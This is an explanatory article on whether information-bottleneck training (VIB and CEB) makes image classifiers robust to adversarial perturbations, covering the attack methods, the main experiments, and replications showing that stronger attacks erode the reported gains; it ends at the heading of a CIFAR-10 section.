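# The information bottleneck as a defence against adversarial examples, and why its robustness gains stall

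## What adversarial examples and the information bottleneck are

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The information bottleneck is the principle that a neural network should be trained to keep what its input reveals about the label and discard everything else. Researchers have tried it as a defence against adversarial examples since 2016, reasoning that a network that discards most of an image also discards most of what an attacker could tamper with. How well the defence seems to work depends heavily on the strength of the attack.

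### The attacker's problem

An image classifier takes an image x and gives each class a score. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to make a loss L(θ, x, y) small, where the loss is large if the network gives the true label y little probability. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image instead, looking for the change δ that does the most damage:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

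Here ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest such change allowed. The images within this budget form a small box around x, called a ball of radius ε. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines x + δ as an adversarial example if it lies inside that ball, is a valid image (every value between 0 and 1), and is misclassified by a classifier that labels x correctly.

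Most experiments use two collections of small images. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, and a common budget for it is 0.3. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs, 32 pixels by 32, in ten classes of animals and vehicles. Its usual budget is 8/255, or about 0.03, a change people barely notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image plain grey, so no classifier can be robust at that budget.

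*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses simple arithmetic to explain why a change of 0.03 per pixel can matter. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of n pixel values. If an attacker raises each value by ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where its weight is negative, the sum rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255 the sum rises by about 0.96, about thirty times the change to any one value. Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

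The same reasoning gives the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. FGSM moves every pixel once in that direction, by the full budget ε. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues got one neural network to misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, and its average confidence in those answers was 97.6%.

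One big step works well only if the loss rises in a roughly straight line across the whole ball. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size is α, and Proj moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the ball. PGD usually starts at a random point in the ball, and the attacker can restart it from other points. An image then counts as broken if any run succeeds.

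Clean accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly when nobody attacks it. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack with a stated budget. Stating the attack matters, as Mądry and colleagues' results show for two networks they had trained to resist attack.

| Data and budget | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | none | 98.8% |
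| | FGSM | 95.6% |
| | PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% |
| | PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | none | 87.3% |
| | FGSM | 56.1% |
| | PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| | PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy is ten percentage points lower under 20-step PGD than under FGSM, only because PGD searches harder for adversarial examples. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy, since an attack can fail on an image even when an adversarial example exists.

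PGD also has settings that people can choose badly, the step size above all. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to take that choice away. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an image survives only if all four fail:

- Two are versions of PGD that begin with a step of 2ε and halve it when progress stalls. One of them maximises the usual cross-entropy loss. The other uses a loss built from the gaps between class scores, because the cross-entropy gradient shrinks to almost nothing when a network is very sure of its answer.
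- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps the ones that help.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and found 48 of them less robust than their original papers had reported, 13 by more than ten percentage points. The measured robustness of a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, but that of two other defences fell from above 30% to practically zero. One common cause of such large drops is gradient obfuscation, in which a network's gradients mislead attacks and make it look more robust than it is.

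### Adversarial training, the defence to beat

The most successful defence so far is also the most direct one: attack the network while it learns. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two layers:

minimise over θ the average, over the data, of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem described above. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the attacked images. For each batch of images, the training procedure runs PGD against the current network, computes the loss on the attacked images, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The attack then starts afresh on the next batch, against the updated network.

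The strength of the inner attack also matters. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained a network on FGSM examples, which cut its error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that with large budgets, a network trained this way learns to handle only the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and has no resistance to PGD. They therefore used seven PGD steps per image for CIFAR-10, which makes training take several times as much computation.

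Making a classifier robust also lowers its accuracy on clean images. The architecture in the table reaches 95.2% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this drop across the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the leaderboard held 98 models from 2018 to 2024, with an average accuracy of 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under AutoAttack. The most robust of them reached 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack. The best ordinary classifier scores 99.5% on clean images.

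Any rival defence has to be compared with these figures. They also explain the appeal of the information bottleneck. If compressing its input were enough to make a network robust, nobody would need to run attacks during training, and the loss of clean accuracy might also be smaller.

### Mutual information and the bottleneck objective

The bottleneck is a statement about mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing tells about another. The definition starts from entropy, H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), roughly the number of yes-or-no questions one needs to pin down A. Mutual information is the drop in that number once B is known:

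I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

A digit chosen from 0 to 9, with all ten equally likely, has an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. Learning whether the digit is odd or even leaves five candidates and an entropy of log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, so parity carries exactly 1 bit about the digit. If the parity is reported wrongly one time in ten, the report carries only about 0.53 bits. If the report is decided by a coin toss, it carries none.

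*Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Shwartz-Ziv, 2021) describes two properties of mutual information. First, a variable Z computed from X alone cannot contain more information about Y than X does. Second, mutual information does not change under any reversible transformation, so a network that reversibly scrambles an image beyond recognition has not compressed it.

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, began with a question about compression. A transcript of a speech takes up far fewer bits than the sound wave and loses nothing about the words. Someone who wants to identify the speaker, however, needs other parts of the signal. So one cannot say which details are worth keeping until one says what they are for. Their solution was to bring in a second variable, Y, and to define the relevant part of X as the part that is informative about Y. For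 a classifier, X is the image, Y is the label, and Z is the representation, the internal code that the network computes from the image before it predicts. The objective is:

minimise −I(Z;Y) + βI(Z;X)

The first term rewards a code for predicting the label, and the second applies a penalty of β, the compression weight, for each bit the code retains about the image. (Tishby and his co-authors put β on the label term instead, so a large β in their paper means little compression.) The setting assumes a chain, Y – X – Z, in which the network computes Z from the image without direct access to the label. I(Z;Y) therefore cannot exceed either I(X;Y) or I(Z;X).

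To see what β does in the digit example, suppose each picture shows its digit clearly. For a code that records only the digit, both information terms equal 3.32 bits, so the score is −3.32 + 3.32β. A second code also records the slant of the handwriting, which takes 2 more bits. Slant adds no information about the digit, so the second code's score is worse by 2β.

- At β = 0 the two codes tie, and a code that copies the whole picture ties with them. The network has no reason to forget anything.
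- Between 0 and 1 the code that records only the digit wins.
- Above 1 each bit costs more than it can earn. The best code is then a constant, which treats every picture alike and is useless for classification.

In real networks, the code becomes useless at a much smaller β, because the networks optimise an approximation of the objective. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016), Alemi, Fischer and colleagues found that the error rate on MNIST rose sharply once β passed roughly 0.01. At that point the code held less than log₂ 10 bits of information about the image, too few to tell ten digits apart.

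These quantities must be approximated because nobody can compute them exactly for photographs. Computing I(Z;X) requires knowing how often each code occurs overall, which means averaging over every possible image, weighted by its probability. For CIFAR-10, that is a distribution over 3,072 values at once, and the training set contains 50,000 samples from it. Alemi and colleagues name two cases where the calculation is feasible, neither of which applies to images: when X, Y and Z are all discrete, as with words in a text, and when all three are jointly Gaussian.

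Every bottleneck defence for images therefore uses a substitute. The variational information bottleneck (VIB) and the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) minimise a computable upper bound on the objective, while other methods replace mutual information with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a different measure of dependence. When such a method fails, it is often hard to tell whether the principle or only the substitute is at fault.

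### Robust features, non-robust features and spurious correlations

What an attacker exploits in an image is a separate question. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that much of it is real information about the label. They call any function f from images to numbers a feature, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they distinguish:

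- A useful feature correlates with the label: the average of y · f(x) is positive.
- A robust feature stays useful under attack: the average of y · f(x + δ) is still positive when the attacker picks the worst δ within budget for each image.
- A non-robust feature is useful on clean images, but the attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

The overall shape of a dog's ears is a plausible robust feature, since a change of 8/255 per pixel cannot alter it. Some non-robust features may be faint patterns that predict the class but mean nothing to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that others may be small, informative details that people do recognise, such as a cat's whiskers.

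Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features carry real information. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they chose a class at random, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, most of the resulting images look mislabelled, such as a dog marked as a ship. A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training.

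The perturbations may also have added a little robust information. A stricter version of the experiment addresses this by choosing each new label from the old one by a fixed rule, so that robust features consistently point to the wrong class. Accuracy on the test images was still 43.7%, so non-robust features do generalise, at least in this data set. They may not account for every adversarial example, though. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that do not rely on non-robust features and seem to exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

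A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature and the label that does not come from the feature causing or defining the label. If most cows in a photo collection stand on grass, then grass predicts "cow", and a classifier may learn to rely on grass. A feature can be spurious without being non-robust, and vice versa, though people easily confuse the two. A green field stays green under a perturbation of 8/255, so it can be a robust feature but still a spurious one. Whiskers are part of the cat, so they are not spurious, but they can be non-robust if an attacker is able to erase them from a small image.

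### Why compression might help

The defence rests on the hope that a network that discards most of its input will also discard small perturbations. A raw CIFAR-10 image takes up 24,576 bits, while naming one of ten classes takes only 3.32. A code close to that small must give the same value to a huge number of different images. An image and its slightly perturbed copy should then usually share a code, and if they do, the prediction cannot change. Alemi and colleagues add that their network maps each image to a spread of possible codes instead of a single point, which makes it harder for a small, peculiar change to affect the prediction.

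This argument has a gap. The objective measures information in bits and does not include ε, the maximum distance between the original image and the attacker's version. Whether a cat-like whisker pattern is present takes only one bit to record and helps predict the label, but an attacker may be able to flip that bit with a change within ε.

Researchers hold four views of what the bottleneck achieves. Alemi and colleagues reported that compression alone, without adversarial examples in training, makes a network much more robust. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, tested such networks with stronger attacks and concluded that gradient obfuscation had probably inflated the earlier results. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, added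 a bottleneck penalty to adversarial training and measured further gains, which supports the more modest view that the bottleneck is a useful supplement. The fourth view is that spurious correlations limit the gains, because a code that keeps whatever predicts the label also keeps misleading predictors.

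## The view that compression by itself makes a network robust

Adversarial training requires choosing an attack in advance. The network learns from perturbations of one kind, up to a set size, and may have little resistance to others. If a network became robust simply by keeping little information about its input, nobody would have to predict the attack. Between 2016 and 2020, Alexander Alemi, Ian Fischer and their colleagues at Google published a series of experiments that seemed to show compression making networks robust.

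In *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, Fischer (2020) stated the hypothesis behind these experiments, that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples partly because they retain too much information about their training data. Fischer wanted a robust network to keep its clean accuracy and withstand an adversary unknown at training time. Adversarial training does not meet the first condition, but Fischer hoped compression would meet both. Korshunova and colleagues, including Alemi, cast doubt on the results in 2021 using stronger attacks, but the results are still the best case for the view.

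### From the principle to a trainable loss

Alemi and colleagues started from the objective −I(Z;Y) + βI(Z;X). The original algorithm for minimising it is infeasible for deep networks, so they derived an upper bound that ordinary gradient descent can minimise. Their method, VIB, uses three distributions:

- The encoder p(z|x) is a network that turns an image x into a distribution over codes z.
- The decoder q(y|z) is a network that predicts the label from a code.
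- The prior r(z) is a fixed distribution over codes that takes no account of the image.

For the label term, write I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z). Training cannot change H(Y), the entropy of the labels. H(Y|Z) is the average of −log p(y|z), where p(y|z) is the true probability of a label given a code. Nobody can compute that probability for photographs, because it depends on every image that could have produced the code. The decoder's estimate q(y|z) therefore takes its place. On average, log q(y|z) cannot exceed log p(y|z). The shortfall is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, a measure of how much they differ that is never negative. This gives a lower bound:

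I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y|z)]

Here E is the average over images, labels and codes. Maximising the right-hand side means minimising the average of −log q(y|z), which is the cross-entropy loss used in ordinary classifier training.

The compression term is I(Z;X) = E[log p(z|x) − log p(z)], where p(z) is how often a code occurs across all images. That is the other quantity nobody can compute. Putting the prior r(z) in its place can only make the expression larger, for the same reason as before, so it gives an upper bound:

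I(Z;X) ≤ E[log p(z|x) − log r(z)] = E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))]

Adding the two bounds and dropping the constant H(Y) gives the VIB loss:

J = E[−log q(y|z)] + β E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))]

Apart from that constant, J is never smaller than the true objective. Training lowers J, but the true objective may be some way below it.

Alemi and colleagues made both the encoder and the prior Gaussian. For each image, the encoder outputs K means μ and K standard deviations σ, and the code is a random draw from the Gaussian they describe. The prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. The KL divergence then has an exact formula, which for one coordinate is:

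½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 has zero penalty and conveys nothing, since it looks the same for every image. Moving the mean to 2 raises the penalty to 2.9 bits. Also shrinking σ to 0.1, which makes the code precise, raises it to 5.5 bits. The encoder is therefore penalised both for placing an image far from the origin and for placing it precisely.

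Gradient descent cannot pass through a random draw directly. The reparameterisation trick, which comes from work on generative models called variational autoencoders, moves the randomness outside the network. The training procedure draws noise η from a standard Gaussian and computes:

z = μ(x) + σ(x) · η

For a given η, the code is now an ordinary function of the encoder's weights, so the procedure can compute how a change in the weights would change the loss.

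### Why small perturbations should have little effect

The argument for robustness is that the bottleneck penalises the information a code carries about its image. The encoder must still place different classes several standard deviations apart to predict labels well. But separating two images of the same class uses bits without improving the prediction, so their distributions come to overlap. If an attacker's perturbation then shifts an image's mean by a small fraction of σ, the distribution of codes and the average prediction barely change. To change the label, the attacker has to push the mean across the gap between classes.

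Alemi and colleagues illustrated this with a two-dimensional code for MNIST, drawing each of 1,000 test images as an ellipse that contained 95% of its codes. As β rose, the ellipses grew relative to the distances between them. At β = 0.1, this small network still predicted well, although its codes made images of the same digit hard to tell apart. At a higher β, the ellipses of different digits merged and the codes lost almost all information about the class.

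Fischer later gave a related intuition about robust and non-robust features. If a code holds only the necessary information, it should scale each feature by its importance for predicting the label. An attacker who exploits a non-robust feature would then have to change it much more, perhaps by more than the perturbation budget allows. Fischer offered this as a hypothesis to test and did not prove it.

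Both arguments assume that a small change to the image makes only a small change to its code, but nothing in J enforces this. The loss adds noise to codes, not to images, and it applies only at the training images. A perturbation that resembles nothing in the training data could still move μ a long way, so the case for the view depends on experiments.

### The 2016 experiments

On MNIST, Alemi and colleagues used an encoder with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, a code of 256 numbers and a linear decoder. With β = 0.001, the VIB network misclassified 1.13% of clean test digits. An ordinary network of the same kind misclassified 1.38%, and adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, lowered this only to 1.34%. The best VIB networks kept between 10 and 100 bits per image, with β just below the value of about 0.01 at which the error rate rises sharply.

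The first attack was FGSM, on 1,000 test digits. The ordinary network's accuracy fell to about 5% at ε = 0.35 and 1% at ε = 0.5. The network with dropout did somewhat better, at 16% and 5%. The VIB networks did better than either, and their advantage grew with β. All of the networks had a clean accuracy above 98.4%, so differences on clean images cannot explain the result. (Alemi and colleagues scaled pixel values from −1 to 1, so these budgets may not be comparable with budgets on the usual scale of 0 to 1.)

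They also used a much stronger attack, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had published the same year. It uses an optimiser to find the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label. The perturbation's size is measured by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, which permits a large change to a few pixels. The ordinary and dropout networks both scored 0% against this attack, while VIB networks scored well above that over a broad range of β. When they used the attack to try to turn ten zeros into ones, it often ran out of iterations against the more compressed networks. Where it succeeded, it had to make larger changes, concentrated in fewer pixels.

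Alemi and colleagues also tested their networks with the noise switched off (σ = 0) and saw no noticeable difference. If VIB made the networks robust, it did so by shaping the weights during training, and the randomness at test time added little. The networks also remained surprisingly resistant to the Carlini-Wagner attack as β approached 0, where the loss hardly penalises information. Alemi and colleagues attributed this to the Gaussian code, which makes the classifier approximately quadratic. Other researchers had proved that quadratic classifiers can be more robust than linear ones. Some of the measured robustness therefore came from the architecture rather than from compression.

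The last test used ImageNet, about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. To save computation, Alemi and colleagues took a large network that was already trained, Inception ResNet v2, and extracted 1,536 numbers per image from its second-to-last layer. They then trained a small VIB network on those numbers, and an ordinary network of the same size for comparison. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack to try to make each network label 30 photographs "soccer ball".

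| | Ordinary small network | Unmodified Inception ResNet v2 | VIB, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 78.75% | 80.4% | 80.12% |
| Attacks that produced "soccer ball" | all | all | 17 of 30 |
| Average L2 size of perturbation | 6.45 | 14.43 | 43.27 |
| Average largest pixel change | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.92 |

The VIB network reached this accuracy with about 45 bits per image. With β = 0, the same network used over 10,000 bits and was slightly less accurate, at 78.87%, so the compression did not reduce accuracy on clean images.

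The robustness was more limited, because in the 13 cases where the attack missed its target, it still made the VIB network give some other wrong label. The network's robust accuracy on the 30 photographs, as usually measured, was therefore zero. However, the attack needed perturbations more than six times as large as those for the ordinary small network, often large enough to see, and the attacker had less control over the result.

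### Penalising only the surplus information

VIB has an awkward feature: it penalises the information that the classifier needs. The bits that identify the label are part of I(Z;X), so the loss rewards them in one term and penalises them in the other. Fischer's conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) separates them. Since the network computes Z from X alone, the information in the code splits exactly into two parts:

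I(Z;X) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;X|Y)

The residual information I(Z;X|Y) is what the code reveals about the image beyond its label. For a code that records a handwritten digit and its slant, I(Z;Y) is 3.32 bits and the residual is the 2 bits of slant. Substituting this into the bottleneck objective and dividing by 1 − β, for β below 1, gives:

minimise −I(Z;Y) + [β/(1 − β)] I(Z;X|Y)

This is the same objective in another form, but it now penalises only the information the code keeps about the image beyond its information about the label. The papers on CEB write the weight β/(1 − β) as e^(−ρ), so a *lower* ρ means more compression. A ρ of 5 corresponds to β ≈ 0.007, a ρ of 1 to β ≈ 0.27, and a ρ of 0 to β = 0.5. Fischer's target is a code that keeps everything in the image that predicts the label and nothing else. For ten equally common classes, that code holds 3.32 bits, and a sufficiently powerful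 network should reach it at ρ = 0.

CEB needs a bound too, and it gets one by giving each class its own prior, q(z|y):

I(Z;X|Y) ≤ E[log p(z|x) − log q(z|y)]

In practice, this takes very little code. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, removed the final classification layer of a standard network, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the output f(x), and put a linear classifier on top. The prior for each class is a Gaussian of the same width, centred on a learned mean μ_y. The KL divergence between two such Gaussians is half the squared distance between their centres, so the average loss is:

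E[−log q(y | f(x) + η)] + ½ e^(−ρ) E[‖f(x) − μ_y‖²]

The loss trains a classifier to work despite noise and pulls each image's code towards the mean for its class. Fischer and Alemi switched the noise off at test time.

They described CEB as the tighter approximation to the bottleneck, because a single prior for all classes fits the codes of any one class poorly. But a few weeks later, Geiger and Fischer (2020) proved in *A Comparison of Variational Bounds for the Information Bottleneck Functional* that neither bound is always tighter when both methods can choose from comparable priors. A poorly fitting prior loosens the CEB bound more, while a poor decoder loosens the VIB bound more. They concluded that tightness cannot explain why CEB networks do better. CEB may be easier to optimise, or it may be a good loss for reasons unrelated to the bottleneck. If the second explanation is right, a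 robust CEB network is weaker evidence for the compression principle than it appears.

Fischer compared CEB directly with VIB by training 60 otherwise identical networks on Fashion-MNIST, small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, with seven values of ρ from −1 to 5 for each method. CEB was more accurate than VIB at every value, and more robust to PGD attacks that tried to turn other garments into trousers. For both methods, robustness rose as ρ fell. At ρ = 0, the estimated information in the code settled at 3.32 bits, as the theory predicts, and the CEB networks were still accurate. Compressing further, to ρ = −1, added little robustness and greatly reduced accuracy. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded every time against the ordinary network and 35.8% of the time against CEB at ρ = 0.

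Fischer also replaced the labels with random ones, so that the images contained no information about them. Ordinary networks began to memorise the random labels after about 40 passes through the data. Networks with either bottleneck and a ρ below 6 never learned them, even after 100 passes. This supports the part of Fischer's hypothesis that the penalty stops a network from storing details that predict nothing. But non-robust features do predict the label, so the experiment does not show that the penalty removes them.

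### The 2020 study on CIFAR-10

In their larger main test, Fischer and Alemi trained 25 CEB networks on CIFAR-10, one for each value of ρ from −1 to 5 in steps of 0.25, and one ordinary network for comparison. All were 28-layer wide residual networks, a standard image architecture, and none was trained on adversarial examples.

They compared these networks with one that Mądry's group had adversarially trained on L∞ attacks, which limit the change to each pixel. They attacked all the networks with PGD under an L∞ budget of 8/255 and also under an L2 budget chosen to be about equally hard for Mądry's network.

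| Network | Clean accuracy | Under L∞ attack | Under L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 8% | 66% |
| Ordinary, with batch normalisation | 97.3% | 0% | 73% |
| Adversarially trained | 87.3% | 45.8% | 45.7% |
| CEB, ρ of 1 or more | 93.9–95.1% | above 45.8% for many | over 80% |

The L2 column is the best argument for a defence that does not depend on knowing the attack in advance. Mądry's network scored 45.7% there, below the 66% of a network with no defence. The CEB networks were not trained against either attack, yet many of them beat Mądry's network even on the kind of attack it was trained against. They also kept the undefended network's clean accuracy.

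The CEB networks provide further evidence. Fischer and Alemi changed only ρ, and robustness tended to rise as ρ fell, as one would expect if compression causes robustness.

Fischer reported similar results for a deeper network trained with a variant of CEB at ρ = 0. Its accuracy on clean images was 97.51%. Under a seven-step PGD attack, it outperformed Mądry's network at every L2 budget and at L∞ budgets outside the range from 2/255 to 7/255. Attacks transferred from other networks did less damage than direct attacks, which Fischer took as a sign that the network's gradients were not misleading the direct attacks.

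The CIFAR-10 study fits the compression view less well in one respect, because high measured robustness required both the CEB loss and the removal of batch normalisation, a common component that rescales the values inside a network using their average and spread across the current batch of images. When Fischer and Alemi left batch normalisation in, CEB networks of this type rarely scored above 10% under the L∞ attack, although a lower ρ still helped. An ordinary network without it scored only 8%. The information bottleneck does not predict this, because its objective does not specify how a network should scale its internal values.

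Compression also had a limit. Networks with a ρ of 1 or more learned, but the eight more compressed ones, with a ρ below 1, collapsed to random guessing, even though Fischer and Alemi started each network with almost no compression and tightened the bottleneck gradually. They cited an explanation from *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (Wu, Fischer and colleagues, 2019). Beyond a sharp threshold in β, the best solution to the objective is a code that ignores the image, so the network cannot learn. In Fischer and Alemi's experience, a larger network can tolerate a lower ρ.

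Collapse is still a problem for VIB. Tavakoli (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, trained VIB networks at eight levels of compression on four image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their accuracy averaged 57.3%. An alternative that kept one trained image network fixed and fitted a small compressor for each level averaged 65.6%, and most of its advantage came at strong compression, where the VIB networks collapsed. The training method therefore seems partly responsible for the problem. In the 2020 results, the trend towards greater robustness stops at ρ = 1 because of the collapse, so we cannot tell from those networks whether it would have continued.

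### ImageNet, and the view since 2020

Fischer and Alemi then trained 86 networks on ImageNet, 80 of them with CEB. They trained whole networks, whereas the 2016 experiment trained only a small addition to a finished one. For each architecture, they picked the ρ that gave the best clean accuracy, without regard to robustness. The attack was PGD with ten steps and a randomly chosen target class, under an L∞ budget of 16/255 or an L2 budget. The table gives accuracies for three architectures, with the ordinary network first and the CEB one second.

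| Architecture | Clean | Under L∞ attack | Under L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no data augmentation | 76.0% → 77.2% | 0.5% → 9.0% | 0.3% → 19.8% |
| ResNet-152, no data augmentation | 77.6% → 78.4% | 0.6% → 16.2% | 0.6% → 29.1% |
| ResNet-152, double width, with augmentation | 79.3% → 80.7% | 0.7% → 20.7% | 0.9% → 32.0% |

CEB improved every number in the table, including clean accuracy. By contrast, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 78.81% to 62.32% in an ImageNet network that Fischer and Alemi cite. The gains from CEB tended to grow with network size, which suggested that even larger networks might gain more.

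Even so, the best CEB network in the table misclassified about four images in five under the L∞ attack. The ResNet-50 result also depended on the details of the attack. In a February 2020 preprint, Fischer and Alemi had used 20 steps at the same L∞ budget, and the table's CEB ResNet-50 scored below 1%. The CEB ResNet-152 scored about 16% in both versions of the paper.

Some researchers still hold the view. In *The Supervised Information Bottleneck*, Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2025) repeated the 2016 ImageNet design with a different pretrained network, Inception v3, and five runs per setting. They compared VIB, CEB and their own variant of VIB, which adds a penalty for overconfident predictions. For images, they again used the FGSM and Carlini-Wagner attacks, leaving PGD and AutoAttack to future work. They also tested the methods on film reviews, with attacks that swap words or introduce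 misspellings. All three bottlenecks made the networks considerably more robust to these attacks, but in most cases the networks lost some clean accuracy, so the study did not reproduce Fischer and Alemi's reported improvement without such a loss.

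## The view that the measured robustness comes largely from weak attacks

Much of the evidence that compression improves robustness comes from networks that withstood FGSM or at most 20 steps of PGD. Such an attack can fail either because there is no adversarial example within the budget or because the search missed one. In 2021, Korshunova and colleagues, including Alemi, searched more thoroughly and found adversarial examples for most of the images that had seemed safe.

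### How an attack can miss

FGSM and PGD work if following the gradient leads to images with a much higher loss. Under gradient obfuscation it does not, even though such images exist within the perturbation budget.

Suppose an attacker may change a single pixel by up to 0.03 in either direction, and the network's answer becomes wrong only when the pixel rises by more than 0.025. If the loss is flat up to that point, its gradient at the original image is zero, so FGSM and a PGD run that starts there both leave the pixel unchanged, even though an adversarial example exists. A random start has a 1 in 12 chance of landing on one, and 50 random starts find one with a probability of about 99%. With thousands of pixel values, a random start will rarely land on an adversarial example, but it may land where the loss slopes towards one.

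Flat stretches like this occur when a network gives the correct class a probability so close to 1 that the cross-entropy gradient almost vanishes. A small gradient alone doesn't weaken PGD, which uses only the sign of each entry, but rounding errors can flip the signs of tiny values or turn them into zeros. On a jagged loss surface, the gradient may be large, but it accurately predicts changes in the loss only over a tiny distance. PGD then overshoots or gets stuck on a small peak where the network still classifies the input correctly.

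In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner traced obfuscated gradients to operations with no usable gradient, randomness at test time, and very deep computations in which gradients vanish or explode. They examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, some unintentionally. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Adversarial training, as Mądry's group practised it, was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

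### How to check for obfuscation

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, collected the usual checks:

- **More restarts and more steps.** They suggest at least ten random starting points. Doubling the number of steps should not make the attack succeed more often. If it does, the attack had stopped too early.
- **Very large budgets.** Accuracy should fall to the level of guessing as the budget grows, and an attack with no budget at all should always succeed.
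- **Several different attacks.** An attack that maximises another loss may make progress where the cross-entropy is flat. An image should count as safe only if every attack fails on it.
- **Attacks that need no gradient.** These include random search and adversarial examples made on another network. They use less information about the target, so they should do worse than gradient attacks. If they do better, the gradients are probably misleading.

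Some of the results in favour of compression fail these checks. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget, so it should always succeed eventually, but it often failed against the compressed networks of Alemi and colleagues and of Fischer. Fischer and Alemi's CEB ResNet-50 lost nearly all its measured robustness on ImageNet when PGD ran for twenty steps instead of ten.

A defence that passes every check may still be weak. Carlini and colleagues describe their list of checks as neither necessary nor sufficient. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise researchers for treating five warning signs from the 2018 paper as a conclusive test. They are particularly concerned with defences that inject noise into a network, as VIB does.

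### The MNIST results under stronger attacks

Korshunova and colleagues repeated the 2016 MNIST experiment, training ten networks for each value of β. All of them scored between 98.2% and 98.9% on clean digits. Under FGSM, the VIB networks again did far better than undefended ones.

But their robust accuracy stayed above 10% even at ε = 0.5, which is too good to be true. With that budget, an attacker can turn every digit plain grey, so no classifier should be right more than about one time in ten. Some of the digits that the VIB networks still classified correctly therefore had adversarial examples that FGSM had missed. (The argument does not apply directly to the 2016 figures, because on the wider pixel scale used there, turning every image grey takes a budget of 1.)

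Korshunova and colleagues next attacked VIB networks with β = 0.01, using PGD at ε = 0.2 with 40 steps of 0.01. Forty such steps are just enough to move a pixel from one edge of the ball to the other, so the result depends heavily on where a run starts. As they added random restarts, the networks' robust accuracy fell to zero. At the smaller budget of 0.1, restarts could push VIB's robust accuracy below that of the undefended network.

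In the replication, robustness to FGSM also peaked at a different value of β, 0.01 instead of the original 0.1. Switching off the noise at test time changed the results, whereas Alemi and colleagues had seen no noticeable difference, so the 2016 conclusion that the noise itself adds little is less secure than it seemed.

### The CIFAR-10 results under stronger attacks

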